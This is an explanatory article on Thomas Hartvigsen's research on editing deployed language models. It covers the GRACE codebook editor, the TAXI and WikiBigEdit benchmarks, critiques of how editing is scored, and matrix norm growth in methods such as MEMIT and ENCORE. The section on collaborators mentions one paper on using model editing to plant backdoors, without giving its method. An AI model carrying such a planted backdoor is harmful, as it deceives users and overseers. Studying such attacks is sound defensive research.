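# Thomas Hartvigsen's Research on Editing and Correcting Deployed Language Models

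## How a deployed model is edited, and where Hartvigsen's work began

Model editing means changing a trained AI model's answers to particular inputs with little computation and without retraining it. It matters most for language models, programs that take in text and return text, because they are expensive to train and many of their mistakes appear only after release. Facts also go out of date, so a model will keep naming officials who have left office until someone updates it. Researchers call changes to a model's facts knowledge editing.

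Thomas Hartvigsen, an assistant professor of data science at the University of Virginia (UVA), has worked on this problem since 2022, when he was a postdoctoral researcher at MIT. Most of his earlier papers concern time series and hospital data. According to his curriculum vitae (Hartvigsen, 2025), he received his PhD from Worcester Polytechnic Institute in 2021, started at MIT in January 2022 and moved to UVA in August 2023.

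In the UVA School of Data Science's *Q&A* from his first autumn there, Hartvigsen gave cost as the main motive for editing models. Models have grown so large that most people who notice a misbehaviour cannot afford to correct it through training. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) reported in *Aging with GRACE* that training LLaMA, Meta's language model, took 21 days on 2,048 processors and cost more than $2.4 million. In the interview, Hartvigsen also called this a power imbalance, since the few organisations that can retrain a model decide what it knows. Editing would give more people that control, because "you can afford to do small updates."

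In later statements, Hartvigsen applies the same idea to medicine. In September 2025 the US National Institutes of Health awarded $1 million to Hartvigsen, Ahmed Alaa of the University of California, Berkeley, and Roxana Daneshjou of Stanford. According to UVA School of Data Science's *Tom Hartvigsen Receives $1M NIH Grant for Multimodal AI*, the money is for methods that let dermatologists correct their own AI tools while the tools are in use. Hartvigsen calls this participatory AI, and he discussed it again that November on a university podcast with Steven Johnson, a professor in UVA's commerce school. According to the newsletter AI Exchange @ UVA (2025), he said that domain experts and end users should shape and correct models, and that good scores on medical licensing questions do not predict usefulness in a clinic.

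### Three tests of an edit

Suppose a model still names Peters as the head of Halden Motors, an invented carmaker, a month after Okafor took over. Someone edits the model using one question, "Who runs Halden Motors?", and one new answer, "Okafor".

Reliability is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the input used for the edit, here that exact question. Generalization is how often it also gives the new answer to rewordings and related inputs, such as "Who is the chief executive of Halden Motors?" Locality is how well the edit preserves the model's behaviour on unrelated inputs. The model should still name the right heads of other carmakers, and its arithmetic should not change.

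These criteria are still in use. *HoReN* (2026) presents a newer editor for long runs of corrections and applies all three, scoring an answer by the share of its tokens (words or pieces of words) that match the target. The measurements vary between papers. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024), Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues averaged generalization over ten rewordings of each edited question and measured locality on a random sample of unedited ones. A random sample is a fairly easy test, because an edit about Halden Motors is much more likely to change answers about other carmakers than answers about rivers.

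An edit can easily pass one test and fail another. If it only stores an exception for one exact string, it does well on reliability and locality but fails on generalization, because the model answers "Peters" again when someone rewords the question. If it pushes the model towards "Okafor" for questions about any company's boss, it looks perfect on reliability and generalization but fails badly on locality.

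Milder versions of both failures occur in practice. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) compared editors on GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, using CounterFact, a standard set of deliberately false facts. Hartvigsen's editor, GRACE, scored 99.57 out of 100 for reliability and 98.59 for locality. It scored 3.77 for generalization, compared with 3.42 for the unedited model. Ordinary finetuning, which continues training on the correction, scored 58.34 for generalization but only 77.56 for locality.

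Lifelong editing is the practice of making many edits to the same model, one after another. The first correction should also still hold after the thousandth, so Hartvigsen and colleagues measured accuracy on every past edit at the end of a whole sequence, along with accuracy on the model's original test data.

### Changing the weights, or leaving them alone

Inside a language model, text becomes lists of numbers called activations, which pass through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms them using matrices of weights, the numbers that training sets. Locate-then-edit methods, of which ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit are prominent examples, rewrite a few of those matrices. External-memory methods leave every weight as it was and keep the corrections in a separate store. (The survey of earlier work by Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing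 in LLMs*, has a third category, global optimization. It includes MEND, which trains a second network to predict the weight changes.)

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, describe locate-then-edit as an unusual kind of finetuning. Before it starts, the method needs a layer, which researchers pick in advance by experiment, and a position in the text, which is the last token of the subject. In the prompt "The head of Halden Motors is", that position is the last token of "Motors".

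No weights change at first. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that ordinary training relies on, searches for an activation at that address which makes the rest of the model produce "Okafor". The search averages over several random lead-in texts, so that the result does not depend on a single context. Only then does the method alter the chosen matrix, so that the matrix yields the new activation by itself. It does this by minimising

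$$L(\hat W)=\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{P}\lVert \hat W k_0^i-W_0k_0^i\rVert^2+\sum_{j=1}^{B}\lVert \hat W k_e^j-v_e^j\rVert^2$$

Here $W_0$ is the old matrix and $\hat W$ the new one. The vectors $k_0$ are inputs whose outputs should not change, $k_e$ is the input that represents an edited fact, and $v_e$ is the activation the search found for that fact. The left-hand sum penalises changes to old outputs, the right-hand sum penalises failure to learn the new facts, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight.

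This is a least-squares problem, so it has an exact solution and needs no further gradient descent. With the vectors stacked as the columns of matrices $K_0$, $K_e$ and $V_e$, the solution is

$$\hat W=W_0+(V_e-W_0K_e)K_e^{\top}\left(\lambda K_0K_0^{\top}+K_eK_e^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

The first bracket is the difference between the output the editor wants and the output the old matrix gives. The other factors steer the change towards directions that rarely appear in the preserved inputs. When the input for Halden Motors closely resembles preserved inputs, reducing one sum increases the other, so the solution is a compromise. MEMIT uses this objective unchanged. ROME requires the new fact to fit exactly, and AlphaEdit adds a projection meant to keep the change from affecting the outputs for preserved inputs.

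Editing a model this way makes it no bigger or slower. But the correction is mixed in with everything else in the matrix, and Hartvigsen and colleagues objected that this makes it hard to trace which edits a model has received.

### How GRACE stores a correction

GRACE (General Retrieval Adaptors for Continual Editing), published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023, is an external-memory editor. It wraps one chosen layer with a codebook, an external store of corrections. Each entry consists of a key (a numerical representation of the input that caused the error), a value and a radius.

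The key is the activation that reaches the chosen layer when the model reads the problem input. For models that generate text, GRACE takes the activation at the last token of the prompt. The value replaces the layer's output. It starts as random numbers, and gradient descent (100 steps in the original experiments) adjusts it until the layers above, which stay unchanged, turn it into the right answer. The radius sets how close a later input's activation must be to the key for the correction to apply.

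When a new question comes in, GRACE finds the key nearest to its activation. If the distance is smaller than that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output. If not, the layer runs as usual. Because the weights never change, users can undo any edit at any time. Microsoft Research's *Lifelong model editing in large language models* (2023) stresses this feature.

Adding corrections takes more care because the regions around two keys can overlap. GRACE adds a new entry if the codebook is empty or if the distance to the nearest key is larger than that key's radius plus the starting radius of a new entry. If the distance is no larger than this sum and the nearest key already gives the desired answer, GRACE expands that key's radius by the starting radius instead of adding an entry. If the nearest key gives a different answer, GRACE adds a new key and sets both radii to half the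 distance between the two keys.

The table follows four corrections through these rules, with a starting radius of 1 and invented distances.

| Correction | Nearest key | Comparison | Action | Radii afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Who runs Halden Motors?" Okafor | none | codebook is empty | add key A | A 1 |
| "Who is the chief executive of Halden Motors?" Okafor | A, at 1.7 | 1.7 is below 1 + 1; same answer | expand A | A 2 |
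| "What is the capital of Kazakhstan?" Astana | A, at 7 | 7 is above 2 + 1 | add key B | A 2, B 1 |
| "Who runs Halden Foods?" Mehta | A, at 1.2 | 1.2 is below 2 + 1; different answer | split A, add key C | A 0.6, B 1, C 0.6 |

Just before the last correction, the question about Halden Foods lay inside A's radius of 2, so the edited model would have answered "Okafor", an error created by expanding A. The split fixes this error but can bring back an earlier one. The reworded question about Halden Motors is 1.7 from A, whose radius is now 0.6, so the model goes back to naming Peters unless another key covers the question. If somebody reports the mistake again and A is still the nearest key, the rewording gets its own key, because 1.7 is greater than 0.6 + 1. Hartvigsen and colleagues noted that their maintenance rules can have big ripple effects, depending on the key, and this is one way that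 could happen.

The starting radius is the main control. A larger radius lets each correction cover more rewordings but raises the risk of applying it to unrelated questions. Microsoft Research gives figures for 3,000 edits to T5, a small question-answering model. With GRACE in the middle of the network, raising the starting radius from 0.1 to 3.0 cut the codebook from about 2,000 keys to about 800, while accuracy on past edits fell from nearly 1.0 to around 0.9. The choice of layer also mattered, since GRACE memorised the edits when placed late in the network, using one key for each.

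In T5, each entry takes only 1,537 numbers: 1,024 for the key, 512 for the value and one for the radius. The edited model ran about 1.32 times slower than the original, and this slowdown stayed flat as the codebook grew to roughly 4,500 entries.

In the main 2023 comparison, 1,000 corrections to T5 (five rewordings each of 200 questions) required 137 keys. The edited model scored 0.96 out of 1 on the corrected questions and 0.69 on its original test, down from 0.72. Plain finetuning, the closest competing method on average, scored 0.82 and 0.56. On GPT2-XL, 1,392 corrections to fabricated biographies required 1,341 keys, nearly one per correction, because nearly every correction was a different sentence.

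### Who led the later studies

Hartvigsen and colleagues identified one weakness of their method under the heading of implication. GRACE edits each behaviour in isolation, so changing a model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID does not update its answer about the second-to-last pandemic.

*TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024), led by Derek Powell of Arizona State University, tests this kind of gap directly by checking whether an edit carries over to the facts it implies. WikiBigEdit, led by Lukas Thede of the University of Tübingen, is a benchmark of more than 500,000 question-answer pairs drawn from real changes to Wikidata. ENCORE, developed in research led by Akshat Gupta at Berkeley, is a locate-then-edit method designed to keep working over 10,000 sequential edits.

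Other projects have first authors at UVA. Arinbjörn Kolbeinsson shared first authorship of *Composable Interventions* with Kyle O'Brien of the research group EleutherAI and Tianjin Huang of the University of Exeter. They combined editing with model compression and with unlearning, the removal of chosen knowledge. Jiaxing Qiu led *ReasonEdit* (Qiu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which edits vision-language models, models that answer questions about images and text together. Its codebook holds explanations that people write when they correct the model.

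Yash Kumar Atri led *Model Editing with Graph-Based External Memory* (2025), written with Alaa and Hartvigsen. Its editor uses a graph neural network to compute updates. According to Hartvigsen's publication list, Dongliang Guo is first author of the paper on BalancEdit, an editor for models that handle more than text, and joint first author with Mengxuan Hu of a paper about using model editing to plant backdoors. Bryan Christ led *Math Neurosurgery* (2024), which presents a method for isolating a language model's mathematical reasoning using only forward passes, without computing gradients.

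## Two tests of edited models: implied facts and half a million updates

Two later collaborations examined questions that the GRACE experiments had left open. TAXI (2024) tests editors on implied facts, and WikiBigEdit (2025) tests them at a larger scale. The longest GRACE runs had only a few thousand edits, far fewer than the number of facts that change in a few months.

### If a cobra were a dog

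TAXI uses categorical edits, which move a subject into a new category. If an editor makes a model classify a cobra as a dog, the model should also answer that a cobra barks and plays fetch, even though neither fact is in the edit. Powell and colleagues chose categories because they make it clear in advance which other facts should change, which is often uncertain with invented edits to real-world facts.

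They wrote the dataset by hand, with 41 categories, 164 subjects and 183 properties in six groups (animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and instruments). Moving every subject into each of the other categories in its group gives 976 edits, which they tested with 11,120 multiple-choice queries. The wrong options include the subject's original category or property and two to four random alternatives.

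The old category has a set of properties $P_{old}$, and the new one has a set $P_{new}$. Consistency is accuracy on $P_{new}\setminus P_{old}$, the properties that only the new category has, such as barking in the cobra example. Invariance is accuracy on $P_{new}\cap P_{old}$, the properties that both categories share, such as having a backbone.

Powell and colleagues edited Llama-2 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, using ordinary finetuning, ROME, and in-context editing. In-context editing leaves the weights unchanged and puts a sentence such as "Imagine that a cobra was a kind of dog" before each question. They gave the same instruction to 19 people, who each answered 100 questions.

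| | Reliability | Consistency | Invariance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited model | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Finetuning | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| ROME | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| In-context editing | 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Humans | not measured | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Random guessing would score about 0.25. The unedited model scores lower on consistency, probably because the old property is among the options and the model picks it. Finetuning changed the category almost every time, but its consistency was no better than chance. ROME's 0.43 partly reflects edits that failed outright. If those failures scored like the unedited model, the successful edits would average about 0.51, still far below the human score. The invariance scores are less impressive than they look because a question about a shared property has the same answer before and after the edit.

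The human result shows that people largely agree on what follows from these edits. It is a fair comparison for in-context editing, where the model was also given the changed fact in its prompt, but less so for ROME, which had to store the fact. Llama-2 7B dates from 2023, and a current model would probably do much better with the same prompt, so 0.47 may reflect the model more than the method. Powell and colleagues did not test GRACE, and they tested only concrete, everyday categories.

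They also found that rare subjects were slightly easier to edit than common ones. ROME's consistency was 0.45 for subjects like the Pekingese and 0.40 for subjects like the Labrador.

Later tests also find that edited models often miss implied facts. Several use RippleEdits, a 2024 benchmark that checks, for example, whether a model told that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son also names Lily-Rose Depp as Jack's sibling. In tests of 100 single edits to well-known subjects, *SUIT* (2025) reports accuracies on such logical consequences of 0.19 for MEMIT, 0.21 for AlphaEdit and 0.26 for its own editor. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports higher scores, 0.33 and 0.50, for two masked diffusion models, but from only nine and eight edits. Even low scores may overstate how well the editors work. *PropMEND* (2025), which presents an editor trained to spread an edit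 to related facts, notes that models can answer some questions about implied facts by copying the edited fact.

Finetuning may work better with more text. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and Dumas, 2025) compared editing methods by how well a new fact holds up in related reasoning, under direct challenge and in the model's internal activations. Prompting and weight editing did poorly. Finetuning often worked when it used many documents that a language model had written to fit the new fact, but facts that contradict basic world knowledge, presumably including the claim that a cobra barks, stayed brittle.

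### Half a million changes from Wikidata

In-context editing had the best scores in TAXI, but it needs the changed fact in the prompt. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) notes that the prompt therefore grows with the number of edits. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) avoids this by storing the corrections and adding only the few that resemble the current question to the prompt. In *WikiBigEdit*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, Thede and colleagues compared RAG with model editors at a scale large enough for this difference to matter.

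The edits come from Wikidata, a public database that records facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Norway, capital, Oslo). An automated pipeline downloads successive snapshots and compares each with the one before. New or changed triples become edits, and unchanged ones are used mainly for evaluation. Filters remove ambiguous triples, such as those where one subject and relation have several objects. A language model then turns each remaining triple into a question and answer. The first version of the dataset covers eight intervals between February and July 2024 and has 506,035 question-answer pairs.

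Several checks accompany the edits. Suppose Wikidata replaces Peters with Okafor as head of Halden Motors. One check rewords the question of who heads the company, and another puts it in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective. To test locality, which means that the edit leaves other facts unchanged, the pipeline picks a similar fact with a different answer, perhaps the head of another carmaker, instead of a random one.

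The two-step check needs a second changed fact, for example that Okafor studied at Uppsala. The model must answer "At which university did the head of Halden Motors study?" without seeing Okafor's name. Only about 3.9% of the changed triples can form such pairs.

Thede and colleagues applied ROME, MEMIT and WISE to this stream. On Llama-2 7B, ROME and MEMIT collapsed within a few hundred edits, for reasons explained in the next section. WISE, which stores altered weights in a side memory and retrieves them when needed, matched RAG for fewer than 500 edits. Its accuracy then fell to the unedited model's level within 10,000 edits. MEMIT avoided collapse when it received all 10,000 edits in one batch, but the edited model was still less accurate than the unedited one. Waiting to collect batches that large would also leave known errors in place.

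The simpler alternatives lasted longer. The RAG system stored every question and answer, and placed the two closest matches before each new question. Thede and colleagues also tested LoRA finetuning, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, with and without model merging. Merging moves the weights only a quarter of the way from the old model to the newly trained one after each of the eight intervals. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for Llama-3 8B.

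| | Edited questions | Rewordings | Character voices | Two-step questions | Locality questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 46.9 | 44.3 | 40.1 | 44.3 | 46.9 |
| RAG | 99.2 | 86.2 | 74.6 | 49.7 | 56.3 |
| LoRA | 62.8 | 56.3 | 46.7 | 43.2 | 46.0 |
| LoRA with merging | 64.8 | 59.8 | 55.7 | 47.7 | 58.2 |

RAG did best overall but took up to twice as long to answer. Thede and colleagues report 78.64% accuracy on reworded questions in their main discussion, but their detailed results range from 82% to 86% for the five models. RAG also had a form of forgetting, even though it changed no weights. As the store filled up, RAG had more trouble finding the right entry for a reworded question about an older edit.

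RAG had a bigger weakness with two-step questions, retrieving both facts for only about 10% of them. For example, a question about where the head of Halden Motors studied resembles the stored question about who runs the company, but it has little in common with the one about Okafor's education. Even when RAG retrieved both facts, the models struggled to combine them.

Plain LoRA led the merged version at first but fell behind after about 100,000 edits. Merging also prevented severe failures. On Mistral 7B, plain LoRA averaged 29% on the edited questions, below the unedited model's 49%, while merging reached 62%. LoRA is a more awkward comparison than RAG for editors that rewrite weights. Their developers can object that RAG takes more computation per question, but neither version of LoRA noticeably slows the model.

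The main comparison unfortunately omits GRACE, which also looks corrections up in a store. *MEMOIR* (2025) partly fills the gap with a run of 15,000 edits to Llama-3 on ZsRE, a standard question-answering dataset. GRACE scored 0.99 for reliability and 1.00 for locality but only 0.28 for generalization, while WISE scored 0.43 for reliability and 0.41 for generalization. MEMOIR's own newer editor scored 0.87 for reliability and 0.78 for generalization.

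GRACE would therefore probably have kept its answers to the exact questions in WikiBigEdit and missed most rewordings. The RAG system was better equipped for rewordings because it compared questions using a separate model built to recognise similar sentences. It also always supplied the two nearest entries, however distant, and left the language model to ignore any that were irrelevant.

All five models in the comparison have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger models might use retrieved facts better, especially in two-step questions, but these results can't show whether they do.

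### Too many facts to edit

Before either benchmark existed, Pinter and Elhadad (2023) argued in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon* that editing would not be a sensible way to keep models factual, however much the methods improved. They estimated from a count of Wikidata entries that there are over 100 million notable facts, and more change every day than anyone could plausibly correct one by one. Someone must then choose which facts to edit, and that choice introduces bias. Popular subjects get attention, while obscure facts can change by accident without anyone testing them.

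Implied facts make the task harder still. Even in symbolic systems, where every fact and rule is explicit, keeping beliefs consistent after a change can be NP-hard, which means no known method does it efficiently in every case. Pinter and Elhadad concluded that editors will at best keep facts roughly consistent. They preferred retrieval, because facts can be updated in a database and the model can cite its sources.

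WikiBigEdit supports much of this. Its pairs arrive at an average of about 3,350 a day. At that rate, the 250 or so edits that ROME and MEMIT could handle represent less than two hours of changes, and the 10,000 that degraded WISE represent three days. The system that performed best is the kind that Pinter and Elhadad recommended. But LoRA with merging kept learning new facts through the whole sequence, which is evidence against the idea that a model's weights can't absorb so many. The benchmark also doesn't address the worry about bias, and it has its own selection problem because, for example, its filters discard subjects and objects written in non-Roman characters.

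Newer weight editors can handle many more edits. *UltraEdit* (2025) presents one that handled 500,000 WikiBigEdit edits, and up to 2 million on its own benchmark. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) found that UltraEdit's performance on one model, Qwen2.5 7B, fell sharply between 400,000 and 500,000 edits. The paper's own editor, StableEdit, kept much more of its performance over the same range. The early collapse of ROME and MEMIT therefore no longer represents what weight editing can do. But stability alone doesn't make an editor better than RAG, and it doesn't show whether an edited model gets implied facts right.

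### What should a model conclude from an edit?

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, raised a more basic difficulty. Editing is a form of belief revision, and philosophers have not settled how a rational agent should revise its beliefs in response to new information. Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both something else, and the edit gives no reason to prefer one answer. If there is no right answer, researchers cannot score an editing method on what the model infers from the edit.

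Another objection is that editing methods lack the context people use to judge a surprising claim, such as who made it and what evidence they have. An editing method usually gets only one input and one output. It is also unclear whether a language model has a single set of beliefs to revise. It may instead reproduce different authors' views depending on the prompt, in which case the editing method might not be the cause of a failure to generalize.

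TAXI overcomes the scoring objection for one kind of fact. People gave the expected answer 86% of the time, so there is a usable standard for what should follow from a change of category. But this works because TAXI uses cases where the consequences are obvious. It also turns true answers into false ones. Hase and colleagues criticised this habit of editing research because it shows little about how well editors fix mistakes. WikiBigEdit is better on this point because its edits come from real changes. Each edit also has a definite new answer, so the edited fact itself is rarely in doubt. It tests consequences only through the two-step questions, where both facts are already among the edits.

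Hase and colleagues built a test in which the correct response to an edit is known exactly. They trained a language model from scratch on sentences about an artificial world in which some facts make others more likely. For example, where a person studied affects their likely occupation. They also trained a Bayesian model, which updates probabilities by the rules of probability theory, on the same data and compared the two models after each edit. The language model's probabilities consistently diverged from the correct ones, which extends TAXI's finding to consequences that are only probable.

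Even so, they wrote that editing "demands a solution", because people need some way to control what language models know. Powell and colleagues were more hopeful, and took the above-chance scores in TAXI as evidence that consistent editing is possible in principle. Pinter and Elhadad also left room for editing as a way to study how models work and check their robustness.

### Scores that depend on seeing the answer

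Another criticism is that editing methods are less reliable than the near-perfect results long reported for them. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six methods on questions that the models had previously got wrong, drawn from three standard question-answering datasets. On one Llama-2 model, the methods fixed an average of 38.5% of the errors, compared with about 96% under the scoring that editing papers normally use.

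Two practices account for much of the difference. The first is teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct earlier part of an answer while testing the next part. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", a model that would have begun with another name is still given "Wilhelm Conrad" and can get credit for "Röntgen". The second is cutting off the output at the length of the correct answer. When Yang and colleagues let an edited model stop by itself, it gave Röntgen's name and then kept repeating it.

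GRACE's score dropped more than most. On Llama-3 8B, with a language model as the judge, it scored 0.992 when the prompt contained only the question and the output was stopped at the correct length. Its score fell to 0.301 when the model's own output determined the stopping point, and to zero when the prompt also contained ordinary task instructions. ROME scored 0.954, 0.478 and 0.556 in the same conditions. Yang and colleagues attribute GRACE's sensitivity to instructions to its weak generalization. The extra text presumably shifts the activation outside the radius of the stored key, so the correction isn't applied.

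They also made 1,000 edits in a row. Under realistic scoring, a finetuning method averaged 40.5% and the other editors averaged 9.3%. GRACE left unrelated answers untouched but got only about 2% of the edited questions right. Even with lenient scoring it reached 0.37 to 0.42, far below the 0.99 that MEMOIR reports for it after 15,000 edits. Its results therefore depend heavily on the data and the set-up.

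TAXI largely avoids these two problems because it compares the probabilities of fixed options instead of asking the model to write an answer. For the same reason, it can't show that an edited model would mention barking unprompted. WikiBigEdit is harder to judge because Thede and colleagues report accuracy without explaining how they score an answer. They describe 82% of the pairs as unsolved, yet their unedited models average between 41% and 50% accuracy. Either partial credit or counting a pair as unsolved whenever at least one model fails could explain the difference. UltraEdit's developers addressed this criticism more directly by also scoring answers with exact matching and with a language model as judge.

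Yang and colleagues still consider weight editing worth pursuing, and present their work as a case for better evaluation. Liu, Xu and colleagues doubt the approach itself in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025). They tested nine recent editing methods on two models by adding "not" to the questions. A model edited to give English as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with some other language. The edited models still answered "English", and all nine methods failed this kind of test on all four datasets. Models edited with the negated sentence also answered "English", with or without "not" in the question.

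Liu and colleagues blame the search for an activation that produces the target answer, because nothing in that search teaches the model when not to give the answer. A crude link between "Darrieux" and "English" is enough to produce it, much as a tiny, meaningless change to an image can fool a classifier. TAXI doesn't rule this out for ROME. A crude link between "cobra" and "dog" could make "barks" more likely than the other options, and TAXI has no questions about what a cobra doesn't do.

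The paper excludes GRACE on the grounds that editors with an external store are a form of RAG. GRACE may still have the same problem, because a GRACE entry also pushes the model towards one fixed answer whenever an input falls within the entry's radius. A question that differs from the edited one only by the word "not" could easily fall within it. RAG has some protection because the model reads the correction as text together with the question.

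## What happens when changes accumulate in one model

ROME and MEMIT usually handle a single edit well, but both collapsed within a few hundred edits on WikiBigEdit. Two 2025 papers led by Akshat Gupta, with Hartvigsen as a co-author, trace this kind of collapse largely to growth in the matrices that editors rewrite. *Composable Interventions* covers another kind of accumulation, in which people edit a model, compress it and remove knowledge from it.

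### Why edited matrices keep growing

The usual measure of a matrix's size is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An update can make the norm larger or smaller, depending on whether it reinforces or cancels the existing weights. Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, found the norm grew in every case they examined. It grew in Llama-2 7B after further training on 20 billion tokens of Python code, and after finetuning on programming questions, with or without LoRA. This growth did no harm, probably because all the matrices grew together.

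Editing methods change only a few of a model's matrices. Gupta and colleagues made 2,000 edits to GPT2-XL and GPT-J with each of four methods, including ROME, MEMIT and MEND. The edited matrices kept growing while the rest of each model stayed the same, and the models got worse at general language tasks.

They also passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through the edited models. ROME edits layer 17 of GPT2-XL. Activations kept their normal size up to that layer and shrank after it, and by layer 40 of a model with 2,000 edits they were about half their original size. Simple classifiers that could identify an activation's layer almost perfectly began to fail just after the edited layer. The later layers were therefore processing inputs unlike those from training.

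It may seem odd that a growing matrix leads to smaller activations. In the follow-up paper, which introduces ENCORE, Gupta and colleagues looked at each layer's contribution separately. A language model's final activation is a sum:

$$h^L=h^0+\sum_{i=1}^{L}a^i+\sum_{i=1}^{L}m^i$$

Here $h^0$ is the initial representation of the text, and $a^i$ and $m^i$ are the vectors that the two parts of layer $i$ add to it. Locate-then-edit methods rewrite matrices that produce a few of the $m^i$. As those vectors get longer, they increasingly determine the direction of the sum. For example, the sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is at 45 degrees to each. If one becomes ten times longer, the sum is within six degrees of it. The total can still shrink because later layers contribute less as the edited layers contribute more.

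In Llama-3 8B, MEMIT and AlphaEdit rewrite layers 4 to 8. After 10,000 edits, MEMIT had increased the norm of the edited matrices to more than 10 times its original value, and AlphaEdit had about doubled it. Layer 8's share of the combined length of all the added vectors rose from 1% to 7% with AlphaEdit and to almost 40% with MEMIT. With MEMIT, the five edited layers together produced 85% of that length.

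An edit succeeds partly because the edited layer's output outweighs that of the other layers, which Gupta and colleagues call "importance hacking". However, the model needs those other layers for everything else.

### Stopping early and penalising growth

They also found that editors overfit, pushing the model too hard towards each new fact. Llama-3 8B gives the facts it already knows an average probability of 0.49. After single edits with EMMET, a version of ROME that can also edit in batches, it gave the new facts an average probability of 0.99.

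ENCORE therefore stops the search for a new activation once the target is the most probable next token in all the random contexts used for the search. Gupta and colleagues let the search continue for a few more steps, depending on the model. The table gives their results for Llama-3 8B.

| | Probability, usual stopping | Probability, early stopping | Seconds per edit, usual | Seconds per edit, early |
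| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EMMET | 0.99 | 0.61 | 7.65 | 1.86 |
| MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.41 | 8.71 | 3.31 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.75 | 0.33 | 9.44 | 3.43 |

With MEMIT and AlphaEdit, early stopping leaves new facts less probable than the facts the model already knew. But after 10,000 edits, early stopping raised edit success for all three methods on both Llama models, presumably because each new edit did less damage to earlier ones.

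The other half of ENCORE limits the size of each weight change. It adds a penalty to MEMIT's objective $L(\hat W)$, which balances preserving old outputs against memorizing new facts:

$$L_{\text{ENCORE}}(\hat W)=L(\hat W)+\lambda_n\lVert \hat W-W_0\rVert_F^2$$

Here $W_0$ is the old matrix, $\hat W$ is the new one and $\lambda_n$ sets the strength of the penalty. The problem still has an exact solution, which differs from MEMIT's only in its last factor:

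$$\left(\lambda K_0K_0^{\top}+K_eK_e^{\top}+\lambda_nI\right)^{-1}$$

The added penalty term, $\lambda_nI$, is a multiple of the identity matrix. Without it, the bracketed matrix can be close to zero in directions that the inputs rarely use, and inverting that matrix then allows very large changes in those directions. The penalty prevents this, but if $\lambda_n$ is too high, the editor can no longer make the edit.

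The next table shows scores on CounterFact for Llama-3 8B after 10,000 edits in batches of 100. They come from the first version of the paper now titled *Lifelong Knowledge Editing Requires Better Regularization*. An edit counts as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, so a score near 50 is no better than chance.

| | Edited facts | Rewordings | Neighbouring facts |
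| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.7 | 63.4 | 52.9 |
| MEMIT with norm penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 |
| EMMET with early stopping | 93.0 | 86.1 | 55.7 |
| ENCORE | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 |

EMMET with early stopping beat ENCORE on edited facts and rewordings of them. ENCORE's main advantage was in preserving general ability. It roughly maintained the original model's performance on six language tasks throughout the run, but Gupta and colleagues used only 100 questions per task, so chance could easily shift a score by five points. The penalty didn't help EMMET or give comparable gains with AlphaEdit, and they leave the reasons open.

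ENCORE still damages neighbouring facts. Liu, Zhu and colleagues reran it for 10,000 CounterFact edits in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026). Llama-3 8B scored 89.8 on neighbouring facts before editing and 57.0 afterwards. GRACE, which avoids norm growth because it changes no weights, scored 88.4 on neighbouring facts but only 10.2 on rewordings.

### The feedback loop behind the growth

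Norm growth would be easier to manage if each edit added a fixed amount. Liu, Zhu and colleagues show that it compounds instead. For the simplest locate-then-edit update, the norm after edit $n$ follows exactly from the norm before it:

$$\lVert W_n\rVert^2=\lVert W_{n-1}\rVert^2+\frac{\lVert v_n^{\text{new}}\rVert^2-\lVert v_n^{\text{old}}\rVert^2}{\lVert k_n\rVert^2}$$

Here $k_n$ is the input that represents the edited fact, $v_n^{\text{old}}$ is the matrix's output for it before the edit, and $v_n^{\text{new}}$ is the output the editor writes in. The matrix's norm grows whenever the new output is longer than the old one. In their measurements, both outputs got longer as the norm grew, but the new one lengthened faster. Each edit therefore tends to make the next one bigger, and the norm grows roughly exponentially. If each edit raised the squared norm by 0.1%, 5,000 edits would make the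 norm about 12 times larger.

A penalty on the size of each update slows this loop but may not stop it, because the outputs the editor writes in can still get longer. Norm-Anchor Scaling (NAS) instead rescales each new output to a fixed length, estimated from trial edits to the original model. If the matrix grows anyway, its old outputs get longer while the new ones don't, so the fraction in the formula becomes negative and the matrix shrinks again.

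NAS takes one extra line of code. On CounterFact with Llama-3 8B, it delayed MEMIT's collapse from 400 edits to 1,500. AlphaEdit, which had collapsed at 4,000 edits, did not collapse with NAS in a run of almost 21,000. In a separate test of 1,000 single edits, NAS did not reduce edit success, so the extra stability doesn't come simply from weaker edits.

NAS also made results less dependent on the order of the edits. AlphaEdit scored 81.8 after 1,500 edits in the usual order but 54.7 when the hardest edits came first. With NAS, it scored 86.3 in the usual order and 87.7 with the hardest edits first.

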